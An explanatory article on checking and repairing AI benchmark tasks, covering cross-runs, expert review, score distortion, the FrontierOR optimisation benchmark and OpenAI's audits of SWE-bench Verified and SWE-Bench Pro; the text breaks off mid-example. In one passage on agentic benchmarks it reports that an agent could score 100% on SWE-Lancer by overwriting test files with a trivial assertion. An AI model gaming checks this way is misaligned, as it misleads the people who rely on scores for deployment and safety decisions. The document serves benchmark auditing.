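# How AI benchmark tasks are checked and repaired: automatic cross-runs, expert review and common errors

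## The parts of a benchmark task and how each can be wrong

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that researchers use to measure what a model can do. Each task has a written description for the model and a way to mark the result, and a model's score is usually the share of tasks it passes. If a question has one short answer, the model's answer is compared with an answer key, the stored correct answer. Many newer tasks have no single right answer, since two correct programs or two good delivery schedules can be very different. For these tasks, benchmark builders write a checker, a program that decides whether a submitted solution passes. The people who write descriptions, answer keys and checkers, increasingly with help from models, make mistakes in all three.

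These mistakes matter outside research because AI companies act on benchmark scores. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 audit, explains that the company uses such results in its deployment and safety decisions. It estimates that about 30% of the tasks in one popular coding benchmark are broken. A model can look less capable of something dangerous than it is if a mistake makes correct work fail, or ready for a job it cannot do if a mistake lets bad work pass.

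### One small task, part by part

One task in HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises, is a simple example of how the parts fit together. The task description, which is the text given to the tested model, asks for a function that takes two lists and returns the elements they have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The builders also write a reference solution, a function they believe to be correct. The checker runs the model's function on stored inputs and compares the results with the expected outputs. These inputs and expected outputs are the test data. For example, given the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], the function should return [2, 3]. The code runs in an execution environment, which here is little more than a Python installation.

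Bigger tasks have the same parts. The documentation *Overview* for Harbor, a framework for running AI agents, describes a task as a directory with an instruction file and separate folders for the environment, the solution and the tests. The test script must write the reward to a file as a number. In SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of real changes to open-source software, the environment is a packaged copy of a whole code repository. The reference solution, called the "reference patch", is the change that fixed the issue in that repository. The model never sees the tests.

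*Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2023) examines a function ChatGPT wrote for the common-elements task. The function found the right elements and sorted them, but its last line converted the result to a set, a Python type that does not keep its contents in order. It passed HumanEval's tests because the numbers happened to come out sorted on those inputs, but it fails when both input lists are [6, 8, 1].

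### When a task is valid

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) defines a task as valid if every solution that satisfies the description passes and every other solution fails. A task can fall short of this standard in two ways. A wrong rejection occurs when the checker fails a solution that satisfies the description. A wrong acceptance occurs when it passes one that doesn't, as it did with ChatGPT's function. A defect is any fault in the task that can cause either error.

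Dan and colleagues found a wrong rejection in a task from the code of *vuls*, a security scanner. The description required the model to use an application's directory name when the proper name was missing. Two agent setups did this and reported "Sample.app", but the test rejected it because the correct output was set to "Sample". The reference patch removes the ".app" suffix, but the description didn't mention removing it.

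The *vuls* failure came from a gap in the description and the HumanEval failure from too little test data, but other parts of a task can also be wrong. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined ten benchmarks for AI agents and found environment faults that can raise or lower scores. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 tasks in the Chrome browser section had stopped working because the live websites they used had changed, which lowered the tested agent's score on that section by 28 percentage points. In SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without solving anything by overwriting the benchmark's test files with a trivial assertion, such as 1 == 1. Checkers can also test too narrow a range of inputs. KernelBench tested code for graphics processors on random numbers but didn't vary the array shapes or memory layouts, which overstated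 the rate of correct code by about 31 percentage points.

A task can meet this standard and still measure the wrong thing, because the standard doesn't cover whether the description itself is right. τ-bench, which simulates customer service, includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and it counts an unchanged database as success. An agent that does nothing therefore passes 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on GPT-4o passes 35%. The grade is arguably right, since the agent didn't change the ticket. To cover such cases, Zhu and colleagues distinguish *outcome validity*, which means that a pass really indicates success at the task, from *task validity*, which means that an agent can succeed if and only if it has the ability being tested. Dan and colleagues similarly treat descriptions that give away the solution as defects, because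 they make a task easier than intended even when the checker grades every submission correctly.

### Cross-runs and expert review

One of the two basic ways builders look for defects is a cross-run, in which they run the checker on solutions whose correct verdict they already know. The checker should pass the reference solution and fail a negative control, which is a submission that must fail. Dan and colleagues ran both checks on all 642 tasks of their revised benchmark. Every reference patch passed, and an empty patch, which changes nothing, failed on every task.

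A cross-run compares the parts of a task with each other, while expert review compares them with the intention or source behind the task. For *FrontierOR* (2026), a benchmark of large optimisation problems from published papers, specialists in the field checked each task's description, mathematics and programs against the original paper.

Builders can easily repeat the cross-run after every edit. A disagreement means that at least one part is wrong, but it does not show which. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because a checker that accepts everything agrees with every reference solution. Builders therefore also need negative controls, which are submissions the checker should reject. An empty submission is about the least demanding negative control possible. For example, HumanEval's tests for the common-elements task would catch an empty function, but they did not catch the function that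 returns its elements in the wrong order.

Two parts can also agree while both are wrong. Another HumanEval task asks for a function that decides whether a date is valid. The reference solution has two conditions, which its author meant as follows:

- reject the date if the month has 31 days and the day is below 1 or above 31;
- reject the date if the month has 30 days and the day is below 1 or above 30.

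The author left out the brackets around the "or" part. Python evaluates "and" before "or", so the second condition means "(the month has 30 days and the day is below 1) or the day is above 30". The 30-day limit therefore applies to every month, so the function rejects the 31st of any month, including 31 December 1999. None of HumanEval's original tests exposed this. The checker would have accepted the same bug from a model, and a cross-run of the reference solution against the checker would have found no error.

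Liu and colleagues found the error by writing their own solutions and comparing their outputs with the originals' on many new inputs. They found defects in 18 reference solutions: ten had faulty logic, five mishandled edge cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. They had to correct these because their improved checker marks a model's function by comparing its output with the reference solution's. The faulty date function had done little harm before, but if they had added the new inputs without fixing it, the checker would have rejected every correct submission when it tested the date 31 December 1999.

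Comparing parts of a task is more informative when they were made independently, because parts with a common origin tend to share errors. In *FrontierOR*, a language model extracts a mathematical formulation from the source paper, and that formulation serves as the main reference for both the program that computes reference solutions and the checker. If the extraction drops a constraint, both programs will lack it, so the first can produce a schedule that breaks the paper's rules and the checker can accept it. A reviewer who has the paper can notice the missing constraint. But a reviewer reading code may well overlook a misplaced bracket that one run on the right input would reveal, so it makes sense to use both expert review and test runs.

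### What defects do to a score

A simple model shows how much is at stake. Suppose that a share *u* of the tasks always fails, whatever the model submits, and a share *w* always passes. The remaining tasks work properly, and a model with true ability *a* passes that fraction of them. Its expected score is

*S* = (1 − *u* − *w*)*a* + *w*.

If *u* = 0.30, *w* = 0.05 and *a* = 0.90, then *S* = 0.65 × 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.635. A model that can do nine tasks in ten therefore appears to do fewer than two in three. A perfect model would score 0.70, and a model with no ability would score 0.05.

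These defects also reduce the differences between models' scores. For two models with abilities *a*₁ and *a*₂, the constant *w* cancels and the difference in scores is (1 − *u* − *w*)(*a*₁ − *a*₂). In the example, a second model with ability 0.80 would score 0.570, so a true gap of 10 points would appear as 6.5. In a benchmark of 500 tasks with these defects, only 325 can distinguish between models.

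The same algebra describes any imperfect marker. Lee, Zeng and colleagues apply it to language models that grade answers in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025), where *u* is the chance that the judge rejects a correct answer and *w* is the chance that it accepts an incorrect one. They show that the score is too high when the true ability *a* is below *w*/(*u* + *w*) and too low when *a* is above it. In the example the threshold is about 0.14, so nearly every model of interest would look worse than it is. If *u* and *w* are known, the true ability can be calculated as *a* = (*S* − *w*)/(1 − *u* − *w*). Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for using an imperfect test to estimate how common a condition is.

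Nobody knows *u* and *w* without an audit, and these shares may differ between models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from a set of biology questions. One model was 4.8 points more accurate than another, but a judge with different error rates for the two models put it 12.7 points behind.

Weak tests in coding benchmarks probably work the same way. They let certain kinds of wrong code pass, and some models write more of that code than others. When Liu and colleagues strengthened HumanEval's tests, ChatGPT's score fell from 73.2% to 63.4%. The open model Phind-CodeLlama's score fell only from 71.3% to 67.1%, which put it ahead of ChatGPT.

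A model can still pass a task whose answer key is wrong. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audits a collection of scanned documents that models sort into categories, and estimates that about 10.5% of the labels are wrong. A model that always named the true category should therefore score about 89.5%. One published score is 98.8%, which a model can only reach by reproducing most of the wrong labels. A score that high measures agreement with the people who labelled the documents, including their mistakes.

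Still, defects can change models' scores without changing their ranking much. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) reports on an image benchmark built from pictures that models get wrong, a selection method that also tends to collect mislabelled pictures. On one half of the benchmark, accepting the corrected labels alongside the original ones raised the score of the best of 103 models from 62.5% to 70.5%. The correlation between the original and corrected rankings was 0.90, where 1 means an identical order.

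### Measuring the audit itself

An audit begins by flagging tasks that appear to have a defect, based on a person's judgment, a model's output or a statistic. A reviewer then decides whether each flag is correct, a step called adjudication. *Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, and *recall* is the share of all defective tasks that the audit flagged. If 100 tasks in a benchmark have defects and an audit flags 120 tasks, 80 of them correctly, its precision is 67% and its recall is 80%. Adjudication provides enough information to calculate precision, but estimating recall also requires reviewing at least a sample of the unflagged tasks to find defects the audit missed.

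Reviewers also disagree, and their raw rate of agreement can overstate how consistent they are. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for agreement by chance. It equals (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₒ is the observed rate of agreement and *p*ₑ is the rate expected if each reviewer gave the same number of each verdict but assigned them to tasks at random. A kappa of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. If two reviewers each mark 10 of 100 tasks as defective and agree on 90 of the 100, chance alone would give 82% agreement, so kappa is 0.08/0.18, or about 0.44. In this example, both reviewers marked the same five tasks as defective and disagreed on ten others.

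## FrontierOR: checkers run against an optimisation solver, then reviewed by 15 researchers

Operations research is the branch of applied mathematics used to plan delivery routes, staff rosters and factory schedules. Good solutions to its problems can be very hard to find, but a short program can usually test whether a proposed solution obeys the rules, so the field is well suited to benchmarks with an automatic checker. *FrontierOR*, published in May 2026 and later revised, takes its 180 tasks from papers in operations research journals. The oldest paper dates from 1992, and 69 of the tasks come from papers published in 2020 or later.

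The tested model receives a prose description of a problem and the formats of the input and output files. It must write a program that solves new instances of the problem, each of which is one set of input data, such as a particular list of customers and trucks. Each task has five large instances, and for the median task even the smallest has roughly 40,000 decision variables and 18,000 constraints.

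The checker first tests whether the program's solution is feasible, meaning it breaks none of the problem's rules. If it is, the evaluators compare its cost or profit, known as the objective value, with that of a reference solution from Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. The main measure counts a solution as a success if it is feasible, has an objective value within 1% of Gurobi's or better, and took no longer to compute than Gurobi's. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026), which announces a competition based on the benchmark, reports that the strongest model, Claude Fable 5, succeeds on 39% of the large instances. That figure depends on 180 checkers and 900 reference solutions, and a language model wrote the first draft of the code behind all of them.

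### How Claude Code built the tasks

The builders used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Claude Opus 4.6 to copy the mathematical formulation from each paper, including the quantities to decide, the objective and the constraints. If a paper gave several formulations, the builders took the one most central to its experiments. Claude Code then recorded how the paper's test instances were set up and wrote a Gurobi program from the formulation. If a paper contained no formulation that a solver could handle directly, the builders derived one and documented their assumptions.

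The formulation was also the main reference for the checker, a separate Python program. The checker tests every hard constraint and the permitted range of every variable, and reports the size of any violation. It also recalculates the objective value from the submitted decisions, so a model gains nothing by reporting a false one.

In one task, from a 2009 paper on airline revenue, checking is far easier than solving. An airline must choose which sets of tickets to put on sale, and for how long, during a booking period of 2,000 time steps. One large instance has 168 products, so there are 2¹⁶⁸ − 1 possible sets. The Gurobi program can't list them all, so it starts with a few and repeatedly searches for another set that would raise revenue. The checker only tests that expected sales on each flight leg don't exceed its seats, that the selling times add up to no more than 2,000, and that no time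 is negative. GPT-5.3-Codex's program overfilled flights on around 40% of the large instances, and the checker rejected those solutions.

The description given to the tested model is based on the paper, the formulation and the file formats, but contains no formulas or modelling terms. For example, a constraint that limits a sum of variables to 1 becomes "each machine serves at most one product per period". The builders also left out properties they considered common sense, such as that physical quantities can't be negative, unless a reader couldn't infer them from the business setting.

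### The automatic loop

The builders ran each task's checker on all of that task's Gurobi solutions. The release that Wang and colleagues describe has 1,080 pairs of an instance and a reference solution. Each task has six, covering the five large instances and a tiny one for quick tests. When a checker reported a violation, the builders looked for the cause in the checker, the Gurobi program, the code that reads the data, the numerical tolerances and the extracted formulation. They repaired the faulty part and reran the checker, repeating this until the checkers accepted every reference solution.

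The builders sorted the faults into two groups. In *checker-side errors*, the checker wrongly rejects an acceptable Gurobi solution. These errors included tolerances that were too tight, constraints that were implemented incorrectly, and mismatches in how the two programs read the data. For example, one program might number customers from 0 and the other from 1.

In *solver-side errors*, the Gurobi program solves the wrong problem or solves the right one inaccurately. It may omit a constraint, contain a wrong objective term, or be badly scaled, meaning it mixes very large and very small numbers. For example, a program might limit the weight in a truck to 1,000,000 times a variable that equals 1 if the company hires the truck and 0 if it doesn't. Solvers treat a value very close to a whole number as whole. If the solver accepts 0.00001 as 0, an unhired truck can carry a weight of 10.

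Solver-side repairs take longer because the stored solution is for the faulty version of the problem, so the builders have to solve the affected instances again. Gurobi can run for up to an hour on each large instance, so correcting one line can require five hours of computing for a single task.

### A delivery problem with three loads

A small invented example shows which faults this loop can find. A company must deliver three loads weighing 4, 5 and 6. Each truck can carry 10 and costs 100. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be 1 if load *i* travels in truck *j* and 0 otherwise, let *y*ⱼ be 1 if the company hires truck *j*, and let *w*ᵢ be the weight of load *i*. The task is to minimise 100 Σⱼ *y*ⱼ under three rules:

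- Σⱼ *x*ᵢⱼ = 1 for every load, so each load travels in exactly one truck;
- *x*ᵢⱼ ≤ *y*ⱼ, so loads travel only in hired trucks;
- Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 10 for every truck, which is the capacity rule.

The loads weigh 15 in total, so the company needs two trucks. It can put 4 and 6 in one truck and 5 in the other, so the correct cost is 200.

Suppose the Gurobi program omits the capacity rule. Gurobi then puts all three loads in one truck at a cost of 100. The checker adds up the weights, gets 15 and reports a violation of 5. The builders compare the program with the formulation, add the missing rule and solve the instance again, which gives the correct reference cost of 200.

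Now suppose that the Gurobi program is right but the checker allows no rounding error. Solvers work with rounded decimals and accept tiny violations, for instance up to a millionth. Gurobi might return 1.0000001 instead of 1 for the load of 4, so the truck that also carries the load of 6 appears to hold 10.0000004, and the checker rejects a good plan. The builders only have to loosen the checker's tolerance and can leave the reference as it is. Wang and colleagues report that the benchmark's checkers typically allow a violation of 0.00001.

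The loop misses the error if both programs lack the capacity rule. Gurobi returns one truck at a cost of 100, and the checker accepts it. A model that applies the capacity rule then submits the correct answer of 200, which fails the 1% test because it is twice the false reference. A model that omits the rule gets full marks. The competition scores a cost by dividing the reference by the submitted value, so the correct answer would get 0.5 and the wrong one 1.

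One wrong subscript in the formulation could cause this. If the capacity rule sums over trucks instead of loads, it becomes Σⱼ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢⱼ ≤ 10. This requires only that each load weigh no more than 10, as all three do, and both programs would contain the same mistake. The description might still mention capacity, since it is also based on the paper. If it doesn't, 100 is the right answer to the question the model was asked, but the task is no longer the one in the paper.

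A checker that accepts every plan also passes the cross-run, because it accepts the correct reference of 200. It would also accept the plan that overloads one truck, so a model that submitted that plan would appear to have halved Gurobi's cost. Submitting the one-truck plan as a negative control would expose the fault.

The cross-run can also miss extra rules. Suppose the Gurobi program wrongly allows only one load per truck, so its plan uses three trucks and costs 300. The checker accepts this plan because it is wasteful but feasible, and a model with the correct answer of 200 appears to beat the solver by a third. If the checker contains the same extra rule, it rejects the correct answer, but the cross-run still finds no problem because Gurobi's plans always obey the rule.

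These cases have a common explanation. For each instance, the cross-run takes one solution that the solver's rules allow and tests whether the checker accepts it. The test always passes if the checker accepts every solution the solver allows. Extra rules in the solver reduce the solutions it allows, and missing rules in the checker increase the solutions it accepts, so both mistakes make agreement easier. The cross-run is therefore poor at finding these mistakes, but good at finding solvers with too few rules and checkers with too many.

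The loop can fail to detect a missing rule even when only the solver lacks it. If the loads weighed 2, 3 and 4, one truck could carry them all, and the reference would be correct with or without the capacity rule. Running six instances per task makes detection more likely, but an instance reveals the omission only if the missing rule would have changed its solution.

### What the experts compared with the papers

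The builders recruited 15 researchers with PhDs to find rules missing from both programs, and matched them to tasks by subfield. Over three weeks, each researcher reviewed about 12 tasks, using a four-item checklist to compare the formulation, the description, the Gurobi program and the checker with the original paper.

- **Formulation.** The extracted model must contain every set, parameter, variable, objective term and constraint in the paper, with nothing missing and nothing redundant. This is where a reviewer should notice the wrong subscript in the capacity rule.
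- **Description.** Every element of the formulation needs a counterpart in the prose, and the prose must not allow several reasonable interpretations. "Each truck can carry 10" is ambiguous if a reader could take it to mean ten parcels.
- **Gurobi program.** The code must match the formulation, or an explicit reformulation that makes it easier to solve. Reviewers also judged whether unavoidable constants were reasonable, such as the factor of 1,000,000 in the badly scaled example.
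- **Checker.** It must test exactly the hard constraints and the permitted values of the variables. It must not enforce preferences, penalties or rules of thumb. A programmer might, for instance, tell Gurobi to fill truck 1 before truck 2 so that it doesn't waste time on identical plans. A submission that uses only trucks 2 and 3 is still correct, and the checker has to accept it.

The main errors the experts reported fall under the same four headings. Some formulations had wrong symbols and indices, and some descriptions were incomplete or ambiguous. Some Gurobi programs had missing constraints or simplifications that the paper didn't justify. One such simplification would be allowing the company to split a load between trucks, which reduces the number of trucks from three to two when there are three loads of 6. Some checkers had tests that were incomplete or that no submission could fail.

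The experts reviewed the tasks after the automatic loop had finished, so every missing constraint and vacuous test they found had already passed a cross-run, as we would expect from the truck example. This is the best evidence in the paper that expert review was necessary.

Such omissions can be very small. In a task about power generation, all generators are off at the beginning, and each has a limit on how much it can produce in the period when it is switched on. Qwen3.8-Max's program limited changes in output from one period to the next but had no rule for the first period. In the tiny instance, its plan called for 166.88 units where the limit was 140. The checker tests the first period separately and rejected the plan.

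A task needed two to three rounds of repair and review on average before it passed. Each expert had about 12 tasks, which meant 24 to 36 reviews in three weeks, or roughly two per working day for someone doing nothing else. Later rounds presumably went faster because the reviewer already knew the paper, but the pace is still demanding for work that includes reading a research article and checking two programs against it.

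### Ambiguous descriptions and Claude's wording

Task descriptions are the hardest part to verify, because no program can test whether a text has a second reasonable meaning. In one published task, a telecommunications network must either route or reject each group of calls. In the description, a rejected group uses an "artificial arc", a fictitious direct link from its origin to its destination. The output format has a true-or-false field for rejection and a list of the links on the group's path.

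DeepSeek-R1's program marked some groups as rejected and also listed their artificial links, with invented negative ID numbers. The checker failed the solution because no links with those numbers existed. *FrontierOR* classifies this as an error by the model, since the rejection field already showed that the groups were rejected. That is defensible, but another reviewer could reasonably have called the description incomplete. According to the description, rejected groups use these links, and the published format doesn't specify that a rejected group's list of links should be empty.

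Claude models came first in both the original and the revised evaluation. Some of their lead could come from the wording, which Claude wrote, if they follow its phrasing more easily than other models do. The builders tested this on 20 tasks.

A sample of 20 tasks can reveal only a large effect. In the revised paper, a search method called OpenEvolve improved on a model's initial programs for the benchmark's 50 hardest tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain in success rate ran from 10.5 to 38.5 percentage points. With 20 tasks, a similar interval would be about 1.6 times as wide, or 44 points from end to end. The interval for rewording a description should be narrower, because rewording probably changes fewer results than a search does. But Claude Opus 4.6 led the original evaluation by only five points, with 31% against 26% for GPT-5.3-Codex, and a wording effect of that size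 would be very hard to detect.

A test of wording also can't cover everything Claude contributed, because Claude wrote the Gurobi programs and the checkers too. If a description allows two readings, another Claude model may be more likely to choose the one built into the checker.

### Testing the claim of a clean version

The builders conclude that repeated repair gave them a "clean final benchmark version". The paper gives readers little basis for judging how clean it is, because it describes the types of error but doesn't give the number found in each category or round. Counts by round would help readers estimate how many errors remain. For example, finding 100 errors in the first round, 20 in the second and 2 in the third would suggest that few remain, while finding 40, 35 and 30 would suggest that many do.

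The paper also mentions no second reviewers and gives no agreement figures. Fifteen experts with 12 tasks each cover 180 tasks exactly once, so most tasks probably had a single reviewer. That person would have decided both what was wrong with a task and when the repair was good enough, and nobody else would have been in a position to notice if they misread the source paper. Having a second expert review even 20 or 30 tasks would have given some idea of how many errors the first one missed.

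FrontierOR also has no negative controls, which is surprising given that the experts found vacuous tests. Negative controls would be easy to add in this field, because a programmer can take a feasible solution and break one constraint at a time by overloading a truck, dropping a customer or starting a job too early. If the checker accepts the altered solution, it lacks a test for that constraint.

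The failed submissions of tested models partly fill this gap, since each correct rejection shows that a particular test works. But the builders' analysis of these failures is not designed to find defective tasks. An expert reviewed 50 cases to refine the instructions for AI agents, which then examined the failed programs and assigned each confirmed error a main cause. All five published categories are faults in the model's program, including wrong formulations, violated output formats and weak search methods.

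Every model that appears in both versions of the paper returned feasible solutions on a smaller share of the large instances in the revised one. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 60% to 47% (422 of 900), Gemini 3.1 Pro from 61% to 46%, and Claude Opus 4.6 from 62% to 57%. Better checkers are one possible reason, but the builders may also have changed instances or generated new programs. At least one rule seems to be stricter. The original checkers replaced a misreported objective value with the recalculated one, while in the revised paper programs failed because the two values disagreed. Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5.3-Codex in feasibility also grew from 2 points to 10 with the revision.

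By November 2026 the team had also published a release of all 180 tasks labelled as audited. Wang and colleagues say it has 1,080 reference solutions that the checkers accept. This confirms that the cross-run still passes after the revisions, but it doesn't show whether the tasks have faults that a cross-run can't find. The competition may reveal some of these, because its organisers publish the checkers for the qualifying round, and competing teams will have a strong incentive to inspect them for missing rules.

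### References that Gurobi could not prove optimal

A solution can pass a perfect checker and still be a poor reference. Gurobi searches for better solutions while calculating a bound that no solution can beat. When its best solution meets the bound, Gurobi has proved that the solution is optimal. If time runs out first, Gurobi returns the best solution it has found, which in the truck example could be the plan with three trucks for 300.

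Of the 900 large-instance references in the revised benchmark, 471 (52%) are feasible solutions without proof of optimality. In the original version, Gurobi failed to solve 46% of large instances to optimality. For the 471 unproven references, the checker's approval shows only that they satisfy the problem's constraints. The reviewers' four-item checklist doesn't cover the quality of reference solutions, but the human review for a similar benchmark, *ORAgentBench* (2026), does.

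Outside users ran into problems with the reference values. In *Épi*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested a research agent on 30 of the tasks, leaving out those with "unreliable reference values". They still considered some of the remaining references weak, so they also compared the agent's solutions directly with those of a second agent. On one vehicle-routing task, both agents beat Gurobi's values by 5% to 17%, one of them with a program that never ran for more than 36 seconds.

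The builders' results show the same pattern. On the 50 hardest tasks, selected partly because they were hard for Gurobi, eight of the twelve models produced better solutions than Gurobi on average, counting only instances where their programs returned a feasible solution. Claude Fable 5's advantage was about 11%. Coming within 1% of the reference is much easier on such tasks than on those with a proven optimum. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that weak references inflate scores in their competition, where an instance can earn up to twice the credit given for matching the reference. For the competition's hidden instances, they take references from longer Gurobi runs or problem-specific algorithms.

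When a solution beats the reference, the reference may be weak, or the checker may have accepted a plan that breaks a rule, as with the overloaded truck. The 429 instances with a proven optimum can help find such errors, because no correct solution can beat a proven optimum by more than the rounding tolerance. If a model's solution does, either the checker is missing a rule or the Gurobi program enforces one that isn't part of the problem.

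For the other 471 instances, the builders could check whether the model's winning solution satisfies the constraints in the Gurobi program. If it does, the reference was probably just weak, although the program and the checker could both be missing the same rule. If it doesn't, the program and the checker enforce different rules, and the task needs further repair.

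## OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro

FrontierOR uses checkers written for the benchmark, whereas most software engineering benchmarks reuse tests that programmers wrote for their own projects. OpenAI has audited three benchmarks of this second kind. In 2024 it screened SWE-bench and released 500 of the tasks that passed as SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 it re-examined part of SWE-bench Verified, stopped using the benchmark and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Five months later it audited SWE-Bench Pro and withdrew the recommendation.

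### How a GitHub issue becomes a task

On GitHub, a website where programmers share and discuss code, users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. To resolve an issue, a programmer submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code that often includes new tests. The project's maintainers discuss it, may ask for revisions, and merge it into the repository if they are satisfied.

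Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had merged, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. They then ran the new tests on the code before and after each change, and dropped the pull request if no test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks. The issue text is the task description, the programmer's change is the reference patch, and the tests check the submitted solution.

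A model has to pass two kinds of test. *Fail-to-pass* tests fail on the old code and pass with the reference patch, so they should show whether the model has resolved the issue. *Pass-to-pass* tests pass both before and after the reference patch and show whether the model has broken something else.

Running the tests before and after the change is a cross-run in which the unmodified code is the negative control. Every SWE-bench task therefore passed a cross-run before publication, but OpenAI's reviewers later rejected about two-thirds of the tasks they examined.

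### Why tests for one fix make poor checkers

Programmers write the tests in a pull request to check one particular change, so the tests can depend on details such as the name of a new function or the wording of an error message. A model that has never seen the change may solve the issue correctly with other names and wording, and still fail the tests. The cross-run can't detect tests that are too strict, because the only correct solution it includes is the one the tests were written for.

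OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function ignored its "copy" setting and asked whether they had missed something. The developers decided in the pull request to phase the setting out, and the test requires a warning with their exact wording, including the version numbers. A model fails this test if it makes the setting work, or if it guesses the developers' decision but words the warning differently.

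Tests from pull requests can also be too lenient. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task from Django, a framework for building websites, in which a program must pass a database password to another program as text. The reference patch converts the password to text first, but the test only tries a password that is already text. Twenty-five patches without the conversion passed. SWE-bench also runs only the test files that the pull request changed. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all the available test files on patches from three coding tools. On average, 7.8% of the patches that had passed the benchmark failed.

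### The 2024 screening

OpenAI recruited 93 software developers with Python experience to review 1,699 randomly chosen SWE-bench tasks. The developers first had to pass a test based on 50 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had labelled by hand. Three developers reviewed each task separately, scoring how unclear the description was and to what extent the fail-to-pass tests would reject valid solutions. Each score ran from 0 to 3, and a 2 or 3 meant a severe problem.

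OpenAI kept the highest of the three scores, so a single reviewer could remove a task. Reviewers found severe problems with the description in 38.3% of tasks and with the tests in 61.1%. OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the sample for these or other major problems, which left roughly 540 tasks. To reach the final 500, it kept as many as possible of the tasks that would take a developer over an hour and chose the rest at random.

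GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original SWE-bench to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified. Scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests that the screening removed unfair tasks and not just hard ones.

OpenAI acknowledged that the rule would discard some good tasks, but it can also let many bad ones through. Suppose 600 of 1,000 tasks have a severe fault, each reviewer notices a fault 60% of the time, and each wrongly objects to a sound task 10% of the time. If the reviewers err independently, all three miss the fault in 0.4³ = 6.4% of the faulty tasks, or about 38, and all three approve 0.9³ = 72.9% of the sound tasks, or about 292. The rule then discards 67% of the tasks, close to the real figure, and about 12% of the remaining tasks are faulty. If reviewers tend to overlook the same faults, the faulty share is higher.

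The screening also focused on whether correct solutions would be rejected. Reviewers didn't score whether the tests would let bad solutions pass, and could report this only in a free-text field for other problems.

### The February 2026 re-audit

By early 2026 the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models' limitations or from flaws in the benchmark. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Tests that reject correct solutions should cause repeated failures, so these tasks were a sensible place to look for such tests.

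At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks, or 82 of the 138. OpenAI divided these into two main types:

- **Narrow tests** (35.5% of the audited tasks) enforce details of the implementation that a correct solution doesn't need. In a task from *pylint*, a tool that checks Python code, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A solution that uses another name fails before any test can run.
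- **Wide tests** (18.8%) check for functionality that the description doesn't ask for. One pull request in *SymPy*, a mathematics library, fixed three separate problems with a function. The task description covers only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

The other 5.1% had miscellaneous problems. Neither of the main types involves tests accepting an incorrect solution, which is to be expected because the sample consisted of tasks that a model often failed.

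OpenAI also found that all the leading models it tested could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks, which indicates that their training data included this material. It stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and advised other developers to do the same and use SWE-Bench Pro.

### The July 2026 audit of SWE-Bench Pro

Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had tried to prevent wrong rejections when they built *SWE-Bench Pro*. They made each task from two consecutive saved versions of a project. The changes to the test files became the checker, and all other changes became the reference patch. Human writers then rewrote the problem and added a list of requirements, based partly on what the tests check. Where necessary, they also listed the function and class names that the tests use. Reviewers dropped tests that were irrelevant or too broad.

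GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the additions and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. Deng and colleagues attribute the gap to wrong rejections, although the extra detail probably also made the tasks easier.

OpenAI first ran an automatic filter over all 731 public tasks. The filter flagged 286 of them as potentially broken, based on the descriptions, the tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then reviewed these 286 in two ways in parallel.

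In one review, agents based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each task several times independently. They could read the repository, run the tests and study how models had failed. A researcher read their summaries and made the final judgment. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark.

In the other campaign, five experienced software engineers reviewed each task. They first formed their own judgment from the description, the tests and the reference patch, and only then used the filter's analysis or the records of models' attempts. This order makes reviewers less likely to accept an automatic explanation without questioning it. They gave each task a label and a severity rating, and sent disagreements and uncertain cases for further review. The engineers found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

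OpenAI sorted the problems into four categories:

- **Overly strict tests** enforce details of the implementation that the description doesn't specify.
- **Underspecified prompts** leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that a model couldn't reasonably infer.
- **Low-coverage tests** check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.
- **Misleading prompts** point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

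In its February audit, OpenAI called overly strict tests "narrow tests" and underspecified prompts "wide tests". The new label for wide tests places the fault in the task description instead of the tests. Both the old and new labels fit the SymPy task, because its builders could have either described all three problems or tested only one.

### A failure over one space

One of the broken tasks comes from Open Library, an online book catalogue, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. The model must write a function that turns an entry in a table of contents into a line of text. The description specifies the spacing exactly and gives this example, in which OpenAI has marked the leading space:

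`[space]| Chapter 1 | 1`

The hidden test requires a line with two leading spaces:

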